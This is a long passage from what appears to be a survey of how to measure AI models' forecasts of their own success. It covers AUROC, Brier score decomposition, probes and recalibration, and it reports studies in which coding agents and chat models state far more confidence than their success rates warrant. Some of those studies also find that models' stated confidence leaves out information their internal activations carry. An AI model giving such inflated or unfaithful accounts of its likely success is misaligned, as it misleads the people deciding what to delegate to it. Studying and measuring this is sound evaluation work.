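Pooling results from different models causes the same problem. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted the success of many coding agents on four benchmarks. Their simplest baseline used only each agent's average success rate, yet its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73 because some agents were much better than others.

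Combining results can also hide a failure. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) describes a model with an overall AUROC of 0.712 on a broad exam. It scored 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Pooling can hide confident error too. Suppose a model forecasts 70% on every task, and succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If the two sets are the same size, its pooled REL is zero, even though it overestimates its success on the hard tasks by 20 points.

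The remedy is to calculate every measure separately for each model and benchmark, then average the results if a single number is necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) does this for four sets of audio and visual questions. Each set then contains fewer cases, which makes the small-sample problem worse.

### Choosing what to compare with

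Different reference forecasts answer different questions. The base rate shows whether a model knows anything about individual cases beyond its overall success rate.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. They therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that knows only the model's overall behaviour, so always predicting no change earns this model a skill score of zero.

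Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a separate base rate for each time period. They gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, which were about world events, not the models themselves. On questions resolved after the Claude models' training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for the base rate. This is a skill of only 0.11 to 0.15, which is less impressive than the raw scores suggest. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the base rate.

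An outside predictor of task difficulty is a harder reference. Ge and colleagues built one from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. The predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

One predictor estimates each agent's ability from its past results, and the difficulty of a new task from features of its description, code, tests and reference solution. Its AUROC on new tasks was between 0.76 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. When the features were instead ones that a language model judged from the description alone, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79. If a model's self-forecast can't beat such a predictor, a user could get equally good advice without asking the model.

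These figures are not directly comparable with a single model's AUROC, because they include the easy distinction between strong and weak agents. A fair comparison would score one agent's forecasts of its own performance against the outside predictor's forecasts of that agent on the same tasks. It should also leave out the reference solution, which nobody has when assigning a new bug.

Comparing a model's self-forecast with other models' forecasts tests whether the self-forecast draws on knowledge specific to that model. In Blandfort and Pawar's behavioural tests, the correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour averaged 0.24 when the model saw the exact questions. The average of what other models predicted about themselves correlated better with the model's behaviour, at 0.35. Some of that advantage probably comes from averaging, which removes noise. But a model's predictions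 also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference in correlation of only 0.02, and averaging doesn't bias this comparison.

Someone delegating work may not care where the information comes from, but someone studying self-knowledge needs the comparison with other models.

### Three signals that calibration error could not separate

Several of these problems appear in one study of confidence signals from October 2026. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested factual recall and three tested mathematics. They compared three signals:

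- *Stated confidence* was one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to numbers.
- *The internal probe* read the model's activations before it answered. The researchers had trained it to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree.
- *Agreement* measured how consistent ten sampled answers were.

The researchers had committed in advance to a prediction that agreement would have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and stated confidence the highest. On the combined test questions, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The 95% interval for the difference between the best and worst ran from −0.016 to 0.027, so ECE could not separate the three methods.

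However, the three figures came from different questions. In a follow-up run, stated confidence was usable on 1,166 questions, the probe on 2,400 and agreement on 2,451. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on 842 questions that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

| Signal | ECE | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
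| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On the same questions, ECE differs between the signals but ranks a worse signal above the best one. Agreement has about twice the ECE of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution and the best Brier score. Its skill relative to the base rate is 0.28, compared with 0.15 for stated confidence. ECE also depends on the number of bands. The values here use ten bands, and the probe's ECE rises from 0.034 to 0.050 with 15.

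Stated confidence has a low ECE because the researchers recalibrated it. Before that, the models rated their confidence at 90 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Recalibration moved stated confidence close to each question set's base rate, as it would for Model C.

Even the resolution figures are hard to interpret, because the 842 questions come from ten combinations of model and question set with different success rates. Recalibrating each combination separately adds information about its difficulty to every signal, which by itself creates resolution when the questions are pooled. If all three signals gained about the same amount from this, the true advantage of agreement within a question set is more than twofold. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation. The study covers one family of small models, so the exact ratio may not carry over to larger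 ones.

The wording of the request also matters. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a label, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The results barely agreed across the three versions, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. Models chose to pass in 27% of the cases where they had stated at least 90% confidence. An evaluator who finds low resolution with one wording should try another before concluding that the model lacks the information to do better.

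### How many outcomes each diagnosis needs

Large overconfidence is easy to detect. Suppose a model says 90% and succeeds 60% of the time. In 20 attempts, a well-calibrated model would succeed 18 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 1.34. The overconfident model would typically succeed 12 times, which is almost 4.5 standard deviations too few. A well-calibrated model would succeed 12 times or fewer in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 attempts.

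Low resolution takes more data to diagnose, because AUROC compares successes with failures and both groups need to be large. With 60 successes and 40 failures, uninformative forecasts produce AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a model whose true AUROC is 0.60 would often be indistinguishable from one that is guessing. This is one reason Kaddour and colleagues' study of agents on 100 software tasks left the ranking ability of its three models uncertain.

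The table shows roughly how many outcomes are needed for a 95% chance of detecting each effect, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The AUROC rows assume a 60% success rate.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of 90%, true success rate 60% | 20 |
| Forecasts of 90%, true success rate 70% | 40 |
| Forecasts of 90%, true success rate 80% | 130 |
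| AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.50 | 50 |
| AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.50 | 160 |
| AUROC of 0.60 instead of 0.50 | 370 |

If the model succeeds at only 10% of its tasks, detecting an AUROC of 0.60 takes roughly 1,000 outcomes instead of 370. Showing that a model has no ranking ability is even harder, because an AUROC near 0.5 in a small sample is also compatible with modest ability.

These numbers are valid only if outcomes are independent. Ten attempts at one task usually give an evaluator less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks, and outcomes on problems that share a solution method tend to be correlated. Evaluators should therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related cases.

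Comparing two forecasters takes fewer cases if both forecast the same ones, because this removes the variation from some cases being harder for both. In Li and colleagues' study, the separate 95% intervals for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.173 to 0.193) and Opus 4.6 (0.181 to 0.203) overlap. But when the researchers took the difference on each question, Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009 on average, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

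Scores for forecasts of behaviour are also noisy because the measured rate is itself an estimate. If a model gives in to pushback on three of ten questions, its long-run rate could be well above or below 30%. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach despite this noise, and excluded tests where the measured rates were too noisy or too uniform to rank. Models that saw the exact questions typically reached about 27% of this maximum, so noisy measurement doesn't fully explain their weak results.

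### What an evaluation should publish

- The number of successes and failures at each forecast value, separately for each model and benchmark. Readers can then recalculate the other measures and choose their own bands.
- REL, RES and UNC with 95% intervals, before and after the small-sample correction.
- AUROC with its interval, calculated within each benchmark.
- The reference forecast, its Brier score on the same cases, and an interval for the paired difference.

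## Low resolution: why forecasts stop telling successes from failures

An AUROC near 0.5 means that a model's forecasts don't separate its successes from its failures, but the score doesn't show why. The model may put nearly every case at the top of the scale. It may forecast too early, before it has done the work that would reveal a problem. Or it may have information about its errors that a question about confidence doesn't draw out. Each cause has a different remedy.

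### When nearly every forecast is at the top of the scale

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* audits a language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers on its devices. Apple's benchmarks cover a private version tuned for particular tasks, so the researchers tested the version that developers can use. They gave it and three open models of similar size the same set of about 2,900 trivia and exam questions, and had each model state its confidence from 0 to 100.

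| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device model | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The Apple model's average stated confidence was 98.8, so its ECE mostly reflects its accuracy, which works out at about 29%. On easier questions that the model got right 90% of the time, its ECE would fall to about 0.09, but its confidence would be no better at picking out the wrong answers. The researchers therefore treat AUROC as the more informative measure. Llama has a much better ECE than the Apple model, but all four models have AUROCs close to chance.

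Other visible features of the answers would have given users little help in spotting the errors. The researchers took 3,019 answers that the Apple model gave with at least 80% confidence and measured 15 such features, including length, readability and hedging words. A classifier trained on these features told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found the same pattern in seven other small models. On 524 trivia questions, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers on average, and two never went below 50%. Their AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, which is above chance but depends on the few answers with lower stated confidence.

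This limit is tight. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of its tasks and forecasts 99% on all but 3% of them. The forecasts best separate successes from failures if the model fails every task in that 3%. Even then, AUROC is only 0.54 and RES is 0.011, so recalibration could raise the model's skill to at most 0.05.

Changing the format doesn't always help. When Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten verbal categories, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the trivia questions right, so the new instructions seem to have disrupted the answers themselves. The original percentages did contain a little information, since a question's average confidence across the seven models correlated with its difficulty at 0.50.

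Using only a few values is a different and milder problem. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), six larger models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. GPT-5.2 gave 85% of its answers one of just three values, yet its AUROC was 0.88. A model can rank its answers well with a few values if it uses the lower ones mainly for wrong answers.

The reported AUROCs for all six models were at least 0.74, but at least one of these values is doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers and got 79% of those right, compared with 78% overall. If these figures all came from the same set of questions, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but the reported value is 0.79.

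Dai and Wang also found that every model gave slightly more informative confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100. When the scale started at 60, the models' answers still clustered near the top. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) instead uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible confidence digit, rather than only the digit it writes. This increased the number of distinct confidence values from at most 12 to at least 630, but raised AUROC by only 0.9 percentage points.

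### When the model forecasts before doing the work

Some errors become apparent only while a model is working on a problem. Kale tested this by asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chance of success before and after they answered 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles.

| Questions | Model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
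| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Trivia | GPT-5.4 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| Logic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Logic | GPT-5.4 | 0.679 | 0.690 |

Only Claude's gain in mathematics clearly exceeds the uncertainty, which is about ±0.09 for each of its two mathematics figures. The gains on trivia were 0.04 to 0.05. Answering a trivia question takes little work, so the answer gives the model little new to judge. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 barely improved, while Claude got worse and its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

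The limit on response length may explain some of the gain in mathematics. Kale capped each response at 450 tokens, or a few hundred words, and a model that is shown its own solution has an easy clue that it failed if the solution breaks off before the end.

Seeing its answer helps a model less when it has made something up. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers into three categories by cause. The models' mean confidence was highest when they had invented facts or misused theorems, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and lowest when the error came from faulty reasoning.

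Models also struggle to forecast whether they will answer correctly when a question depends on knowledge that is rare in their training data. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events. On these questions, GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.52 before it answered and only 0.58 afterwards, while Claude's was 0.56 before and 0.62 afterwards. Translating the original English questions into Marathi changed calibration much less, so the language was probably not the main problem.

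Later forecasts are therefore most useful when the work produces something the model can check. Even then, they don't always help. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, coding agents ranked tasks no better after seeing the finished patch than before.

Claude's rise from 0.500 to 0.791 also doesn't prove that it lacked useful information before solving. GPT-5.4 scored 0.719 on the same problems before solving them, so the questions contained some signs of difficulty. Claude may not have detected those signs, or it may have detected them without using them in its forecast.

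### When another question draws out more

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted to know whether asking models about something other than confidence would reveal more about their errors. After each answer, the models rated their confidence, their effort, how well they had understood the problem and how able they were to solve it, along with three more emotional qualities.

They compared each model's most predictive rating, usually effort or ability, with its confidence rating. The average gains in AUROC, in percentage points, were:

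| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open | 8.4 | 8.9 |

These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results. Murphy's decomposition avoids this problem by following one rating across all models. Averaging the published figures for the 12 models gives:

| Rating | REL, standard | RES, standard | REL, hard | RES, hard |
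|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |

Effort had about twice the resolution of confidence on both sets. The difference was largest for some open models. For the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, confidence had a resolution of 0.000 on hard tasks and effort had 0.055. The difference was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 0.045 for confidence and 0.054 for effort, and ability had a higher resolution than either (0.071).

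Effort ratings have an advantage over confidence ratings partly because they cluster less at the end of the scale. Models gave the maximum confidence rating 37.3% of the time, but gave the minimum effort rating, which corresponds to the highest chance of success, only 6.0% of the time. Confidence ratings also predicted failure better on tasks where they varied more. The two causes can therefore occur together, since a question about confidence can elicit little information partly because the answer is so often 10.

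The best question depends on the task. The following AUROCs combine results from all 12 models:

| Type of task | Confidence | Effort | Best single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.86 (ability) |
| Carrying out a procedure | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.77 (effort) |
| Quick judgement | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 (ability) |
| Slow, step-by-step reasoning | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 (effort) |

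Effort is a poor guide on factual questions, since a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one. Across all 17 task categories the researchers compared, average AUROC was only slightly higher for effort (0.68) than for confidence (0.66). Using whichever rating was best in each category gave an average of 0.71.

Pooling tasks of different difficulty probably raises these AUROCs, as in the previous section's examples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that ratings predicted failure better in subject areas where difficulty varied more. In a side test comparing effort and ability ratings with more elaborate ways of asking for confidence, several AUROCs reached 0.89. But that test included one task that models got right 89% of the time on average and another that they got right 4% of the time, so a rating could score well just by separating those two tasks.

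To check whether the models' effort and ability ratings reflected only general difficulty, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate how hard each problem was for a language model and for a person. After they accounted for these difficulty ratings, effort still helped to predict success on hard tasks for six of the 12 models, and ability remained informative for most of them. This suggests that the effort and ability ratings carry information beyond general difficulty, though one model's opinion is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

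The models gave all these ratings after answering. Ratings given beforehand matter more to someone deciding whether to delegate a task, and in a separate test of those, effort ratings had no consistent advantage over confidence ratings. Six models rated each question before deciding whether to answer or pass. The researchers sorted the questions by rating and measured accuracy as they included more of them, starting with those the model rated most favourably. Effort ratings ordered the questions better than confidence ratings for Gemini 3.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and worse for the other four. Averaging each model's ratings of effort, ability and confidence ordered them better than confidence alone for five of the six.

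### How to tell absent information from unspoken information

To find the cause of low resolution, an evaluator can start with the simplest check, counting how often the model uses each number. The evaluator can then compare the stated forecasts with other signals on the same cases: agreement among repeated answers, the output of a probe trained on the model's internal activations, and forecasts made later in the task.

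| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost all forecasts are the same, but a probe at the same moment separates successes from failures | The scale is saturated |
| Forecasts vary but don't separate the cases, while a probe or a different question does | The question draws out too little |
| Nothing separates the cases before the work, but later forecasts or probes do | The information is not there yet |
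| Nothing separates the cases at any point | The information may be absent |

The Apple model's forecasts were flat, but agreement among its answers was much better at telling its successes from its failures. In a second test, where the model could write freely, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on mathematical word problems. When the researchers instead sampled five answers to each question and measured how well the answers agreed, AUROC rose to 0.75 and 0.79. They then had the model decline to answer when the samples disagreed. It answered only 28% of trivia questions, but its accuracy on those was 83%, compared with 43% when it answered everything.

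Repeated sampling shows that errors are predictable, but not that the model had the information to predict them when it stated its confidence. Disagreement among the answers appears only after the model does the extra work of generating them. Probing the activations from which the model produces its forecast tests more directly whether the information was there.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* uses probes before and after solving on five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Before solving, the best probes had a higher AUROC than stated forecasts by 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. This is information the models had but did not state. The probes improved further once the models had answered:

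| Subject | Probe before solving | Same activations, improved training | Probe after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Some of the information behind the difference between the first and last columns was already in the activations before solving began, and the ordinary probe failed to find it. The middle column's predictor also reads only those activations, but the researchers trained it to match the later probe's estimates instead of right-or-wrong labels. It recovered much of the difference.

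Probes' advantage over stated forecasts was smallest in mathematics, which fits the idea that some of the information doesn't exist until the model works through the problem. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with probes that read a model's activations after the question but before the answer begins. Probes trained on trivia predicted success better than stated confidence did on other kinds of factual question, but predicted it poorly on mathematical reasoning. This is weaker evidence that the information was absent, because a probe trained on trivia may not transfer to mathematics.

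Several other comparisons suggest that models have information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where small models' stated confidence was close to chance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence based on token probabilities. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), probes also beat stated confidence on calibration and ranking, which is why researchers have tried training models to state the probes' estimates.

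*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the gap. The researchers trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe is a list of weights on the model's internal numbers, and the two lists were almost unrelated (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). A model may therefore represent its chance of being right separately from the confidence it is about to state.

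A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model reasoning at length, while a small neural network using the same activations had 0.76. The neural network did worse than the linear probe on a related task, predicting success rates instead of single outcomes. Evaluators should try more than one kind of probe before deciding that a signal is absent. They can also probe at several points in the generated text, as *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) did after 10%, 20% and larger shares of it.

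A successful probe also needs to be tested among questions of the same type, because it may have learned only which subjects are harder. The same comparisons apply to a model's forecasts of its behaviour, with measured rates of that behaviour in place of successes.

Some outcomes are unpredictable because a model can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. In the earlier example of two benchmarks with success rates of 90% and 30%, if every task within a benchmark has the same chance of success, a forecaster who knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.81 and a skill score of 0.375. No forecast made before the attempt could be expected to do better. Running each task several times gives an estimate of this limit. If a model's forecasts are already close to it, neither a better question nor a better probe will help much, and the remaining uncertainty can only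 shrink once the attempt is under way.

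## Confident error and what recalibration removes

Model A avoids confident error by forecasting its overall success rate every time. AI agents rarely do this and usually forecast far more success than they achieve, and the gap tends to be largest on hard tasks.

### Coding agents before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model forecast whether it would succeed. Some forecast before the work began, using the task description and the existing code. Others saw the finished patch, with instructions either to review it normally or to look for bugs before forecasting.

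| Model and success rate | Forecast made | Mean forecast | AUROC (95% interval) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | −0.5 |
| | After, ordinary review | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | −0.8 |
| | After, bug hunt | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | −3.5 |
| | After, ordinary review | 77% | 0.51 | −2.8 |
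| | After, bug hunt | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | −0.7 |
| | After, ordinary review | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | −0.8 |
| | After, bug hunt | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | −0.3 |

The skill scores compare each published Brier score with the score a constant forecast of the model's success rate would get. All nine are negative, which means the constant forecast would have beaten every one of these agents.

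A general overestimate explains only part of the shortfall. After an ordinary review, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.40. Lowering them all by 39 percentage points, so that their mean matched the success rate, would cut the score to 0.25. That is still slightly worse than the 0.23 from forecasting the base rate for every task, because the forecasts vary from task to task without tracking success closely enough.

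The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence about ranking. The mean forecasts are 20 to 77 points too high, while the sampling error in each success rate is about 5 points. The evidence about ranking is limited because each model succeeded at only 22 to 35 tasks, and nearly all the AUROC intervals reach down to 0.5.

Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts on failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts on successful tasks put it below 30%. The share for failed tasks was 72% after an ordinary review and 45% after a bug hunt. These shares alone don't show whether a model can tell its failures from its successes. A model that forecast 75% on every task would have a share of 100%, and one that forecast 65% on every task would have a share of zero, though neither could tell them apart.

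Asking a second model for its prediction would not have revealed most of the errors. Before starting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence under three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. It suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. This can't be the full explanation for the coding agents, because they were overconfident before any work existed and were also overconfident about other models' work. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's confidence averaged 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. All four averages were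 far above the success rates.

A warning doesn't remove the overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found every model overconfident on the 1,140 shorter tasks, which were Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark, even though the prompt said that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

### Forecasts that move without becoming more informative

An agent halfway through a task has more information about the problem than it did at the start, so its forecasts should start to separate the attempts that are going well from the rest. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by collecting forecasts after the coding agent had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.

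| Model and success rate | Mean forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

All three models became less confident, but mostly by about the same amount on successes and failures, and only Gemini's ranking improved. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19, while its ranking stayed close to chance. Claude went from overestimating its success by 31 points to underestimating it by 10. Its forecasts fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on the tasks it failed (38), so the drop in confidence was, if anything, misleading.

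Forecasts moved the other way in a larger experiment by Barkan and colleagues. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told each model that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it solved the task.

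All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became clearly less overconfident. The Sonnet models' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC at first. But their forecasts also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps their AUROC was below its starting value. Several Sonnet models ranked their attempts much better when the researchers asked them, after submission, whether their solution worked. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than at the first step.

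It isn't clear why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task, while Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and had a separate agent read the partial work. In both studies, a change in a model's average confidence was a poor sign that it had become better at predicting which attempts would fail.

Current models are still overconfident, but their confidence can rank their forecasts more usefully. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, control a simulated person in 100 household tasks. Before acting, each model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave its confidence that this forecast would be exactly right. ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.55, but AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, so most of these models resemble Model B. Part of that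 AUROC probably comes from the mix of tasks, from simple gestures to chores with several goals. After acting, the models judged more accurately what they had achieved, but their confidence also rose, and ECE was still between 0.09 and 0.35.

### Too little response to difficulty

Models can be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right, but their errors differed between sets. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, while most were underconfident on school-level science questions.

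These question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers designed one in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have reached, and the model guesses their age at death. It also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability for any guess.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the hardest and easiest questions, while the probability of being right rose by 82 points.

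People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation that doesn't require a general tendency towards overconfidence. If confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

The models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. When the best achievable probability fell by one point, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.17 points in the models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 points in the others. For Claude Haiku 3, it rose by almost exactly one point, so the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

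### How recalibration works

Two common recalibration methods work on log-odds:

logit(f) = ln(f / (1 − f))

A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, 85% has 1.73 and 98% has 3.89. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by a slope a, adds a constant b and converts the result back to a probability:

corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × logit(f) + b))

*Temperature scaling* is simpler because it only divides the log-odds by a single number T, called the temperature, without adding a constant. A temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%. Both methods are usually fitted by choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable.

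*Isotonic regression* sorts past cases by forecast and, without using a formula, replaces each forecast with the success rate of the cases that received it. Whenever a group with a higher forecast succeeded less often than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined success rate.

Model B's two groups succeed 84% and 36% of the time. Its best-fitting Platt correction has a slope of 1.04 and a constant of −2.37, and its best-fitting temperature is 3.9.

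| Correction | 98% becomes | 85% becomes | REL | RES | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 85% | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.312 | −0.30 |
| Temperature scaling | 73% | 61% | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.219 | +0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 84% | 36% | 0 | 0.058 | 0.182 | +0.24 |
| Isotonic regression | 84% | 36% | 0 | 0.058 | 0.182 | +0.24 |

Temperature scaling does worse because it can't move a yes-or-no forecast from above 50% to below it. It has to leave B's weaker group at 61%, although that group succeeds only 36% of the time. The constant in Platt scaling removes this restriction.

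Recalibration can correct a model's average forecast and still leave its individual forecasts poor. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports token-based confidence for 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task. Mean confidence was 97.3%, but only 53.4% of the placements were correct. Recalibrating with a temperature of 16.5 lowered mean confidence to 53.1%, near the success rate. However, ECE was still 0.157, and the Brier score was 0.271, worse than the 0.249 from always forecasting the success rate.

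The slope in Platt scaling can correct forecasts that respond too little to difficulty. If a single model had made the two average forecasts from the lifespan questions, a slope of 2.26 and a constant of −0.76 would turn 34.2% into 9.6% and 80.5% into 92.0%. Subtracting the same number of points from both could not do this, because one is too high and the other too low. But a slope can only widen differences that already exist, so it could do little for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence was about the same on hard and easy questions.

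Neither scaling method can change a forecast of exactly 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) evaluated Jev, a commercial model that picks one option from a list and returns a probability rounded to two decimals. About three-quarters of its answers put 1.00 on one option, so the researchers did not correct its probabilities before evaluating them. Evaluators with such forecasts can use isotonic regression, or replace 100% with a slightly lower number before scaling.

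### What recalibration leaves unchanged

All three corrections lowered Model B's REL and left its RES at 0.058. Any strictly increasing correction, meaning one that always keeps a higher forecast higher, can lower REL but can't change RES, because it preserves both the ranking of the forecasts and the groups in Murphy's identity.

Platt scaling is strictly increasing only if its slope is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports positive slopes in all 22 combinations of model and task tested. A negative slope would mean that the model gave higher forecasts to cases that succeeded less often. Platt scaling would then reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. RES would stay the same because the original forecasts already contained the same information.

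Isotonic regression can lose a little resolution when it merges groups. On the open conjectures from earlier, ChatGPT solved three of the eight problems in its 80–89% band but not the only problem in its 90–99% band. Isotonic regression would merge these bands and forecast 33% for all nine problems. Temperature scaling can also slightly change the ranking of a model's forecasts when the model chooses among three or more options, because the corrected probability of the top option depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other options.

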